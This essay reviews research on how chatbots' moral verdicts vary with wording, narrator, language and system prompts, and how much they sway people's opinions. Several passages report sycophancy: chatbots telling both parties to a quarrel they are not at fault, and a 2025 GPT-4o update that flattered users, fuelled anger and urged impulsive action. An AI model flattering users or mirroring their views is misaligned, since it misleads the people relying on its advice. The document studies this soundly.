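In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) found that a little randomness helped groups of people solve a problem together. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 online games, each on a network with 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple, could change colour at any time, and saw only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach an arrangement in which no two neighbours had the same colour. In most games, simple bots took three of the positions.

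Groups without bots often got stuck with a conflict even though each player had made the best choice given their neighbours' colours. Someone had to make things worse before the conflict could be resolved. Bots that chose a random colour 10% of the time, and otherwise tried to avoid conflicts, helped when they were in the positions with the most neighbours. With bots in those positions, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103.

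The bots differed in randomness (0%, 10% or 30%) and in position (central, peripheral or random). Of the nine combinations, only central bots with 10% randomness led groups to do clearly better than those without bots (p = 0.015). With nine comparisons, one such result is more likely to arise by chance, although a test of all the conditions together also found differences (p = 0.024). Central bots with no randomness left people stuck in conflicts for longer, while those with 30% made the whole network less stable. Another experiment with 340 people found similar benefits when players knew about the bots.

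An advisor that tosses a coin for every verdict is far more random than the successful bots. Players in the colour game can also all recognize a solution and are paid to find one, whereas people who disagree about forgiveness or euthanasia may not agree on what would settle the question. The experiment supports the idea that occasional unexpected advice can help people out of a deadlock, which is a different benefit from preserving disagreement.

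### Several assistants and more varied ones

Two experiments from 2026 tested more directly whether variety among assistants preserves variety among their users, though they used writing tasks rather than moral questions. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people. Each person wrote one argumentative and one creative essay with no AI, with one assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence.

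The researchers then measured how similar the ideas in different people's essays were. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not (p = 0.065). Both kinds of help improved the essays by about the same amount, and people with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

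The researchers randomly gave each person in the one-assistant group either Claude or ChatGPT, yet the group's ideas were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Spreading a population across two companies' models may therefore not be enough to keep its ideas varied. The different roles, or the chance to hear from both assistants, could have made the difference, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

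In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) compared one fixed model with a mixture of five models that also took on various personas. People wrote very short stories or suggested hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People working alone blamed aliens, a passing cloud or an artist erasing an illusion. Three answers from the single model all involved dark matter.

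Nguyen and colleagues measured diversity by how much two randomly chosen answers differ. If a share x of people use the AI, the diversity of the whole population is

(1 − x)² · D_H + x² · D_A + 2x(1 − x) · D_HA,

where D_H is the diversity among people working alone, D_A the diversity among AI users, and D_HA the average difference between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. With the single model, diversity generally fell as more people used it, most steeply when they simply copied its answers. The mixture gave higher diversity in most settings. In several cases, diversity was greatest when only some people used the AI, which can happen because answers from the two groups may differ more from each other than people's own answers do.

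Diversity also depended on who wrote the final answer. When the single model only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers themselves, the hypotheses were more diverse than without AI and the stories were slightly less diverse. The researchers simulated the different levels of AI use by mixing answers from separate groups, so they did not observe people deciding whether to use it.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the same measure of diversity is the chance that two people hear different answers, 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes. It is highest when a fair coin toss decides each verdict, which shows how poorly it measures the quality of a disagreement. It doesn't account for people's reasons, so it counts two people as diverse if they disagree only because of a coin toss, but not if they favour assisted dying for different reasons.

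### Hearing only one side

When an AI advisor varies its verdicts, both answers reach the public, but each person sees only one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a call for AI developers to move from distributional pluralism to answers that present several defensible positions at once. Such answers would avoid this problem.

Defenders of varied verdicts can reply that people hear the other side from each other. If five friends have all asked the same question and p is 0.7, there is an 83% chance that they have heard both verdicts between them. But few people ask the advisor any given question. If one person in ten does, someone who has asked and has four friends has about a 16% chance of having a friend who heard the opposite verdict. That friend would also have to mention the verdict, and might present it as their own opinion.

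### Leaving guidance to chance

It also seems wrong for the guidance a person gets to depend on luck. Two women in the same situation might ask whether to take back an unfaithful husband and get opposite answers, for reasons that have nothing to do with their marriages.

One reply is that the advice people get has always depended partly on luck, such as which friend answers the phone. But people usually know something about their friends' values and can allow for them. They can also ask about the experience and convictions behind a friend's advice. An advisor that would have argued the opposite case just as readily has no such convictions behind its answer, even if its arguments are good.

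Another reply appeals to the fairness of lotteries. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. They report that Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors, wants firms to partly randomize how they screen job applicants. This reasoning suits jobs because there are not enough for everyone, but good advice is not scarce in that way, and an advisor that can argue both sides can give both women both arguments.

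Letting chance decide the verdict is easiest to defend when the reasons on each side are evenly balanced, because then neither woman gets worse advice than the other. But each would still be missing an important fact, that her question was close enough for a coin toss to decide the answer.

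## How random the verdicts are, and what they vary with

The effect of an advisor's inconsistency depends on what its verdicts vary with. To find out what they vary with, researchers ask chatbots the same moral question many times and change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the narrator or the language.

The trolley problem has become a poor test because ChatGPT stopped taking sides on it. Krügel and colleagues had to reuse its answers from December 2022 for their follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Much of the later evidence comes from everyday conflicts.

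### The same question, asked again

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole to four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other person was, everyone was, no one was, or it was unclear.

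Each model first judged every post three times with nothing changed. GPT-4.1, the most consistent, gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent, did so on 87%.

Three runs can miss a good deal of variation, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva also collected 15 answers to each of 200 posts and calculated their *normalized entropy*:

NE = −(1 / log K) · Σ_k p_k · log p_k.

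K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and p_k is the share of answers that gave verdict k. NE is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. If 12 of the 15 answers blame the narrator and 3 blame the other person, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and NE is (0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609) / 1.609, or 0.31. A split of 8 to 7 gives an NE of 0.43.

The averages ran from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A model would score 0.043 if it split 8 to 7 on one post in ten and never varied on the other nine. On most questions, then, these models are nothing like a coin toss. The average verdict p for a particular text is usually close to 0 or 1, even where the public is divided. (The researchers used a setting that makes answers less random than the usual default, so ordinary users may see somewhat more variation.)

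Results for newer models look similar. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each. Each answered in both an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which it reasons before replying. The yes-or-no verdict varied between repeats on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Madur had set three of the models to be as predictable as possible, which lowers these figures. Switching from instant to thinking mode changed the usual verdict on 1% to 9% of the scenarios.

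This consistency implies a great deal of shared randomness. Before anyone asks a question, we may not know which side the advisor will take, but once training has settled it, nearly everyone who sends the same text hears the same side. If d is the chance that two identical requests get different verdicts, and the advisor says "right" to half of all questions, the correlation between two people's verdicts is

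ρ = 1 − 2d.

When a model's answers to a question vary between two verdicts, two runs differ about two thirds as often as three runs fail to be unanimous. So d is about 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek V3, and ρ is about 0.95 and 0.82, respectively. Real users do not send identical texts, which lowers the correlation. But even if their descriptions differed so much that a quarter of all pairs got opposite verdicts, ρ would still be 0.5, fifty times the level that already undoes most of the cancellation in a population of a million.

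### Changes of wording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite every post in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. Three were surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, and six added a short cue meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, next to the share of unaltered posts whose verdicts differed across three runs.

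| Model | Three runs disagreed | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Overall, surface edits changed no more verdicts than chance did. For GPT-4.1, though, they changed nearly twice as many as chance did, so some of its apparent randomness is sensitivity to irrelevant detail.

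These figures overstate how often the judgment of the narrator changes. A move from "the other person was at fault" to "no one was" counts as a flip, but neither verdict blames the narrator. Only 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame.

The flips were also concentrated in unclear cases. Of the verdicts that blamed no one, 54% flipped, compared with 9% of those that blamed the other person. Rewording a post was more likely to flip a model's verdict if that verdict had already varied when the model judged the original wording repeatedly. An advisor is therefore inconsistent mostly on questions where its answer can influence people most, because they are unsure too.

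Studies that use simpler rewording find a smaller effect. In Madur's test, models gave the original and paraphrased versions of a scenario the same verdict 90% to 100% of the time. The test used only ten pairs, so a score of 90% means that one pair got different verdicts, and the true rate could easily be 20 points lower.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, reported contradiction rates of up to 78%. They gave three small open models four scenarios, each with three differently worded questions for each of three ethical theories. They then translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers within the same theory. The 78% rate (7 of 9 pairs of answers) comes from questions about duties and rules in a single scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Averaged over all four scenarios,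 the rate was 25% for questions about duties and 22% for questions about consequences, and many combinations of scenario and theory had no contradictions.

Many of the questions also differed in substance, not just wording. One suggested that the lie violated a universal duty to tell the truth, and another that telling the truth put a rigid rule ahead of a vulnerable person. The model leaned cautiously towards accepting the lie both times, but the principles it gave contradicted each other. That contradiction would matter to someone who adopts the advisor's reasons, but it wouldn't show up in a count of verdicts.

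The largest test of newer models suggests that they have fairly stable moral positions but express them unreliably in yes-or-no answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with 20 established dilemmas. The models' ratings of how acceptable each course of action was stayed much the same across 24 versions of the question. But many of their yes-or-no answers depended on whether the question was "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?", and on which option came first. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions. With reasoning on, its score moved 0.70 closer to zero.

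Huang described the pattern with a formula. If θ is the model's own position on a course of action, from −1 (against) to 1 (for), the chance that its answer favours the course is

σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The form of the question shifts the answer by m in either direction, and s measures how gradually the answer changes with the model's position. As with the Reddit posts, wording affects the answer most in close cases. With m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model that is exactly torn favours the course 82% of the time under one form of the question and 18% under the other, while a model at 0.9 favours it more than 95% of the time under both.

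People who disapprove of an act may tend to ask "Is it wrong?", while people who approve may tend to ask "Is it all right?" A model inclined to say yes would then agree with both groups, and one inclined to say no would contradict both. Huang found both inclinations. When the options had neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no", GPT-5.6 Luna favoured whichever one meant yes. But none of the prompts revealed an opinion, so these inclinations are not sycophancy in themselves.

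They may also matter less in ordinary conversation, where people get paragraphs instead of one word. When Huang let the models answer in free text, they chose a course of action in 97.5% of answers, and their choices closely tracked their ratings. Current models can evidently give a definite answer to a classic dilemma when asked what they would do.

### Changes of narrator

Changing the point of view altered more verdicts than any other change to the posts. Retelling a post in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", changed 27% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's slang changed 21%. On 38% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after surface edits but changed with the point of view. The variation among real users is probably smaller, because few people describe their own quarrels in the third person and the instructions to the models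 changed along with the format.

Verdicts can be sensitive to the narrator without mirroring, which means moving towards the asker's opinion. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when the post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the posts, adding such self-justification increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and κ was slightly negative. Reporting that other people had criticized the narrator increased the share by 4.3 points.

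A more direct test of mirroring is to give a chatbot both sides of the same quarrel. Klem and Peters (2026) did this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 conflicts from the same forum and the consumer versions of four chatbots. For each conflict, they submitted the original post and a version from the point of view of the other person, whom the forum had blamed. Gemini told both people that they were not in the wrong in 21% of the conflicts, Claude in 38%, DeepSeek in 43% and ChatGPT in 45%. Chance explains little of this, because three separate runs agreed in 91% of cases on whether the chatbot had cleared both people.

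These figures allow a rough estimate of κ. Suppose a chatbot automatically takes the asker's side with probability κ and otherwise judges the conflict on its merits, finding exactly one person at fault. It sides automatically with both askers with probability κ², and with only one of them with probability 2κ(1 − κ). In half of the latter cases it clears the other asker on the merits, which adds κ(1 − κ). The total probability of siding with both is therefore κ, so the estimates are the percentages above, from 0.21 for Gemini to 0.45 for ChatGPT.

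These estimates could be too high. A chatbot that cleared half of all narrators based on accidental features of each text would clear both sides in a quarter of conflicts without favouring anyone. On that assumption, the share of conflicts in which it clears both sides is [(1 + κ)/2]², which puts κ at about 0.34 for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. Counting how often a chatbot blames both people would help decide between the two assumptions.

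Even at 0.34, an otherwise even-handed chatbot would tell 67% of people that they were in the right, and at 0.45 it would tell about 72%. By the earlier calculation, either rate would on average make someone who was 60% sure they were in the right more certain, and someone who was 75% sure slightly less certain.

Reducing randomness does not reduce mirroring. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue well. The share of its verdicts that depended on the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, but it still sided with both narrators in about 45% of conflicts.

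Klem and Peters also found that researchers can easily misjudge what the public sees. Most use models through an API, an interface for programmers, instead of the consumer app. Through the API, ChatGPT's model cleared both sides in 20% of conflicts, less than half its rate in the app, while DeepSeek's did so in 82%, nearly twice its app rate.

A model's verdict can depend on who is asking, even when the asker expresses no opinion. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, held 12,000 short conversations with two small models. The user first talked neutrally about work in one of 20 professions, then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 36 points between professions. It rated lawbreaking as more wrong when the user seemed to be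 a debt collector or repossession agent than when they seemed to be a community organizer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ratings varied by up to 22 points. It rated killing close to 100 for almost all users.

This kind of variation could create new divisions in public opinion. A debt collector and a community organizer who both start out undecided about an unlawful protest might come away with different views of it. But the models gave only a number, and larger models may respond less to such hints.

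### Changes of language

An advisor may also give different answers in different languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini how justifiable various acts were, using questions from two international surveys in the languages respondents had used. They asked each question ten times in each language and compared the model's average answers with those of each country's population.

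The model's answers differed considerably between languages, but they often didn't match the views of each language's speakers. They matched best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western countries and the rest of the world were also smaller in the model's answers than among real people. On issues such as divorce, abortion and euthanasia, the answers clustered around values typical of the West. The model condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes in nearly every language, more strictly than most populations do. On political violence, however, its answers varied more between countries than people's own views did.

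In terms of the working model, each language has its own average verdict, shared by everyone who asks in that language. People within a country would hear much the same thing, which favours homogenization there. Verdicts would differ between countries, but mostly by less than the countries already disagree, which would draw many of them closer together. However, GPT-4o mini is an older and smaller model, and the study did not test whether newer ones have the same pattern.

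### Changes that reach everyone

Users of the same app also share the instructions the company gives its model before each conversation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the effect of such instructions on 1,200 of their original and rewritten posts. They asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for the explanation first, or moved the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Any two arrangements produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. On unaltered posts, moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. Four models that reason at length before answering were not much more stable.

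A fourth arrangement, with no instructions, is closest to how people normally write to a chatbot. On unaltered posts, the models then gave no clear verdict 21% of the time, and the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Another model had to sort these free-form answers into the five categories. Human raters often disagreed about the category, but much less about whether the narrator was to blame. An advisor's average verdict therefore depends partly on how its developer sets it up, and a developer who rewrites the advisor's instructions could change many verdicts for all users at once.

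A change to an AI model can reach all its users quickly. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

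OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of the company's testers had felt something was off, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

This update changed κ for all users, but it did not give them all the same verdict. Such an update moves the average verdict everywhere at once towards whatever most askers already believe. Other updates may change the answers to particular questions. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a little under a year. Klem and Peters note that on May 5, 2026, it replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant.

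Companies update their models separately, but the models often agree anyway. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, two different models chose the same verdict out of five 63% to 77% of the time. All five models Madur tested reached the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed in instant mode, and 6.7 in thinking mode. Philosophers have long disputed many of these 21 cases, so being able to choose between companies still gives people some variety where it matters most.

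### The missing measurement

Nearly all of these studies start from a text that the researchers chose or rewrote. But the effect on public opinion depends on how verdicts vary when many people ask about the same thing in their own words, using chatbots that may draw on their earlier conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann came close to studying this, because their participants wrote their own messages about shared decisions. However, they measured the balance of the chatbot's arguments rather than its verdicts, and their chatbot had no information about its users' past.

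A better study could give a thousand people the same realistic dilemma and record their opinions and political party. Each person would then consult the assistant they normally use and share its reply with the researchers. The share of replies that said "right" would give p. The difference in that share between people who leaned towards "right" and people who leaned towards "wrong" would give κ directly. With 500 people on each side, the margin of error for κ would be about 6 percentage points. Sending each person's message several more times from the same account would separate the effect of chance from the effect of wording, and comparing members of different parties who held the same opinion would show whether the verdicts varied with party.

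Shared randomness would be harder to measure. A study of one dilemma on one day would capture only one shared draw, however many people took part, so the researchers would have to repeat it with many dilemmas and after each major update.

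## How far one verdict moves a person, and for how long

An advisor's verdicts, consistent or not, change public opinion only as much as people let each one change their own. In the working model, this amount is the advisor weight, α, and the trolley experiment gave an estimate of about 0.38. Later experiments suggest values from almost zero to nearly 0.6, depending on the question, how people gave their answers and how long the researchers waited before asking again.

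### Verdicts with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the arguments in ChatGPT's answers had caused the original effect. In May 2023 they took two answers from the first experiment, one for pushing the stranger off the bridge and one against, and made a second version of each that kept the advice but left out the argument. The results cover only the 1,269 people who could recall the advice and its source, a restriction the first experiment also used.

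| Named source | Argument included | Approval after advice for the push | Approval after advice against it | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 0.54 |
| A moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 0.57 |
| A moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 0.59 |

Giving reasons did not measurably increase the advice's effect. When the advice came from ChatGPT, the gap in approval was 11 points wider without an argument, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

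Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it included an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues think people find a moral dilemma uncomfortable, accept any advice that gets them out of it, and justify their choice afterwards. Among participants who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT saw less moral authority in the source but found the same words more plausible.

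Another possibility is that the trolley problem has one obvious argument on each side, and a bare verdict is enough to remind people of the argument for it. Reasons seem to matter more when they contain new information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, chatbots argued about British politics, and each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. Participants in a five-minute paid study may also go along with advice because they have little reason not to. Neither the original study nor the follow-up had a group without advice, so neither can rule this out.

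### Everyday dilemmas

The estimate is much lower for more ordinary questions. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice on each dilemma and then answered on a slider. The advice always favoured the selfish option for one group and the altruistic option for the other. The two groups' answers differed by about 13 points out of 100. In the working model, opposite verdicts leave people α apart, so α is about 0.13.

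That is a third of the original trolley estimate, but much of the difference could come from using a slider instead of a yes-or-no question. Suppose that starting opinions about pushing the stranger are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and that α is 0.13. After the verdict "right", the 69% of people who started above 0.43 end up above 0.5 and answer yes. After the verdict "wrong", only the 31% who started above 0.57 answer yes. A small shift in opinion would then produce the 38-point gap of the first experiment.

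In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment of a trolley-type dilemma after an AI argued against it. Here too, some of them may have been nearly undecided to begin with.

In a second study by Landes and colleagues, 490 people answered a dilemma before and after advice, and their answers moved by 18.5 points on average. The average counts movement in either direction and includes the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. The researchers had also picked two dilemmas on which the advice had worked in the first study.

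### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

One small experiment found that shifts in moral judgment after talking to a chatbot were larger two weeks later than on the same day. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight mild offences from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Four of these conversations were about the offence, and the other four were about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to try to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5.

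When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. If we treat the end of the scale as the chatbot's verdict, α (the share of the distance to the verdict that ratings moved) was 0.08 for leniency and 0.22 for strictness right after the conversation, and 0.10 and 0.25 two weeks later.

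The apparent growth is weak evidence that such effects strengthen over time. Neither increase after the first day was statistically significant, only 47 people returned, and only 26 of them had given any ratings for the chatbot to raise. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate something again. At the follow-up, participants gave significantly lower ratings to offences they had first rated above 5 but had not discussed, so some of the two-week shift would probably have happened without persuasion. Unlike this chatbot, an ordinary advisor is not instructed to change anyone's mind.

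In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots' effects on people's moral inclinations faded somewhat over two weeks. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with either a chatbot that reasoned from moral rules or one that reasoned from consequences. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 (59% of the original) and 0.73 (74%). Each chatbot had argued for the same principle 20 times, which an inconsistent advisor would not do.

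Studies of political persuasion are much larger and have followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points out of 100, compared with about 7 for reading a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI's effect on opinions about British policies had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders, including champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

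| Study | Topic | Effect at first | Share left later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Mild moral offences | 0.5 to 1.25 points on a 9-point scale | All of it after two weeks, partly through drift |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations | 59% and 74% after two weeks |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British politics | About 10 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% after one month |
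| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies | 12.9 points out of 100 | 14% after 5 to 10 months |

If a shift in opinion shrank by 60% every month, almost nothing would be left after five months. The 14% suggests that the fading slows and a small part of the shift lasts. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different chatbots and questions, and the two that lasted longer than two weeks were not about private moral dilemmas.

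Asking again could make up for some of the fading. Suppose someone hears the same verdict every month, each conversation moves their opinion 10% of the remaining distance to the verdict (α = 0.1), and 39% of any shift survives until the next conversation. After several months, each conversation would leave their opinion 15% of the way from its starting point to the verdict, and this would fall to 6% before the next one. If the verdicts varied at random, many of one person's shifts would offset each other. Hackenburg and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

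### Chatbots without such instructions

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six leading models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and the models were not told to persuade anyone. Most participants discussed one of 12 policy topics, which together covered 65 proposals, while a control group talked about travel. In the policy conversations, individual opinions moved an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for questions about American politics, and 1.30 points for questions about how chatbots should behave.

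These averages also include the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer twice, so the conversations themselves probably had a smaller effect. We also can't turn the averages into a value of α without knowing where each chatbot stood on each proposal. The conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same. That gap had shrunk by 0.31 points when people discussed the same proposals with one another in organized meetings with balanced briefings. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason for the difference but did not test it.

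An experiment with real money found that advice had no statistically significant effect on how much people gave to charity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who got no advice. People still found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than the human advice.

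The advice may have had little effect because it was too close to what people already intended, rather than because α is near zero. The amounts ChatGPT suggested averaged £36.70. Even if everyone had given that much, donations would have been only about £6 higher than without advice, barely more than the margin of error. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it accommodated people, and it endorsed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations.

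Accommodating advice also makes people's reports of their own behaviour hard to interpret. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Some of them may already have been planning to do what the AI advised.

### Trolley problems and settled convictions

An advisor's verdict will probably change people's views on abortion less, and for less time, than their views on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save others. Few people have thought much about the bridge case, and nothing in their lives depends on the answer. But many have held a view on abortion for decades, share it with their family or congregation, and have heard the main arguments against it. In the days after they hear the verdict, other people will keep reinforcing their old view.

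Strong convictions also lie further from the middle of the slider. If half the population starts at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9, an advisor weight of 0.13 moves opinions but changes nobody's yes-or-no answer. The same weight produced a gap of almost 38 points when opinions lay between 0.3 and 0.7.

A direct test would give the same people advice on a trolley problem and on abortion, and compare the shifts. The closest evidence is a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans. Participants either discussed the 20 dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or answered them alone, then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights and assisted dying. The rule-based chatbot made people more inclined to follow rules, and people with that inclination were less supportive of ten of the policies. The estimated effect through this inclination was largest for abortion, where we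 would expect a smaller effect if convictions were especially hard to move.

However, this estimate covers only one indirect route and doesn't measure how far the chatbot changed people's views on abortion. People who lean towards moral rules may oppose abortion for other reasons, such as religion, and the analysis cannot fully separate those reasons from the leaning towards rules. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no significant indirect effect on people's views of any of the policies.

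Other findings suggest that settled views move less. In Rathje and colleagues' study of polarized issues, standard chatbots did not change attitudes. Some of the larger effects also come from questions that researchers chose because opinions on them could move. Teng and colleagues picked offences that people rated near the middle of the scale, and Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters choose the policies they expected to argue most persuasively.

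### Contradictions that users rarely see

People might give an advisor less weight if they knew it had told someone else the opposite. But each user normally sees one answer, and asking again would seldom reveal a contradiction, since identical requests usually get the same verdict. Two people who had quarrelled would be more likely to find one if they compared their answers, because ChatGPT often sides with both.

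Seeing an advisor make mistakes doesn't necessarily reduce its influence. In their second study, Landes and colleagues had participants ask a chatbot for advice on other problems before it advised them on the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless answers. One participant, who asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, was told to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. The participants who got useless answers gave the chatbot's advice an average rating of −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with +38 in the other group. Yet its advice on the dilemma, which was sensible, influenced both groups about equally. Afterwards, the rating from the group that had received useless answers rose to about zero.

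A third study by the same researchers found, as the trolley follow-up did, that good reasons made advice no more persuasive than no reasons. It also found that absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. People seem to check whether the answer they are given is good enough, without thinking much about the advisor's record.

In contrast, *Algorithm aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that Krügel and colleagues cite, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. The findings may differ because a wrong forecast is plainly wrong once the outcome is known, while nothing comparable happens after a moral verdict.

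Neither kind of study shows people an advisor contradicting itself on the question they are asking. That could reduce their trust more than an unrelated mistake would, because it casts doubt on the answer they were about to use. If they stopped trusting the advisor on that question, α would fall to zero. If they gave both verdicts equal weight, the effect would be the same as a single answer of 0.5, which pulls everyone towards the middle. They might also keep the verdict they like and forget the other, as people do when they retry until they get the answer they want.

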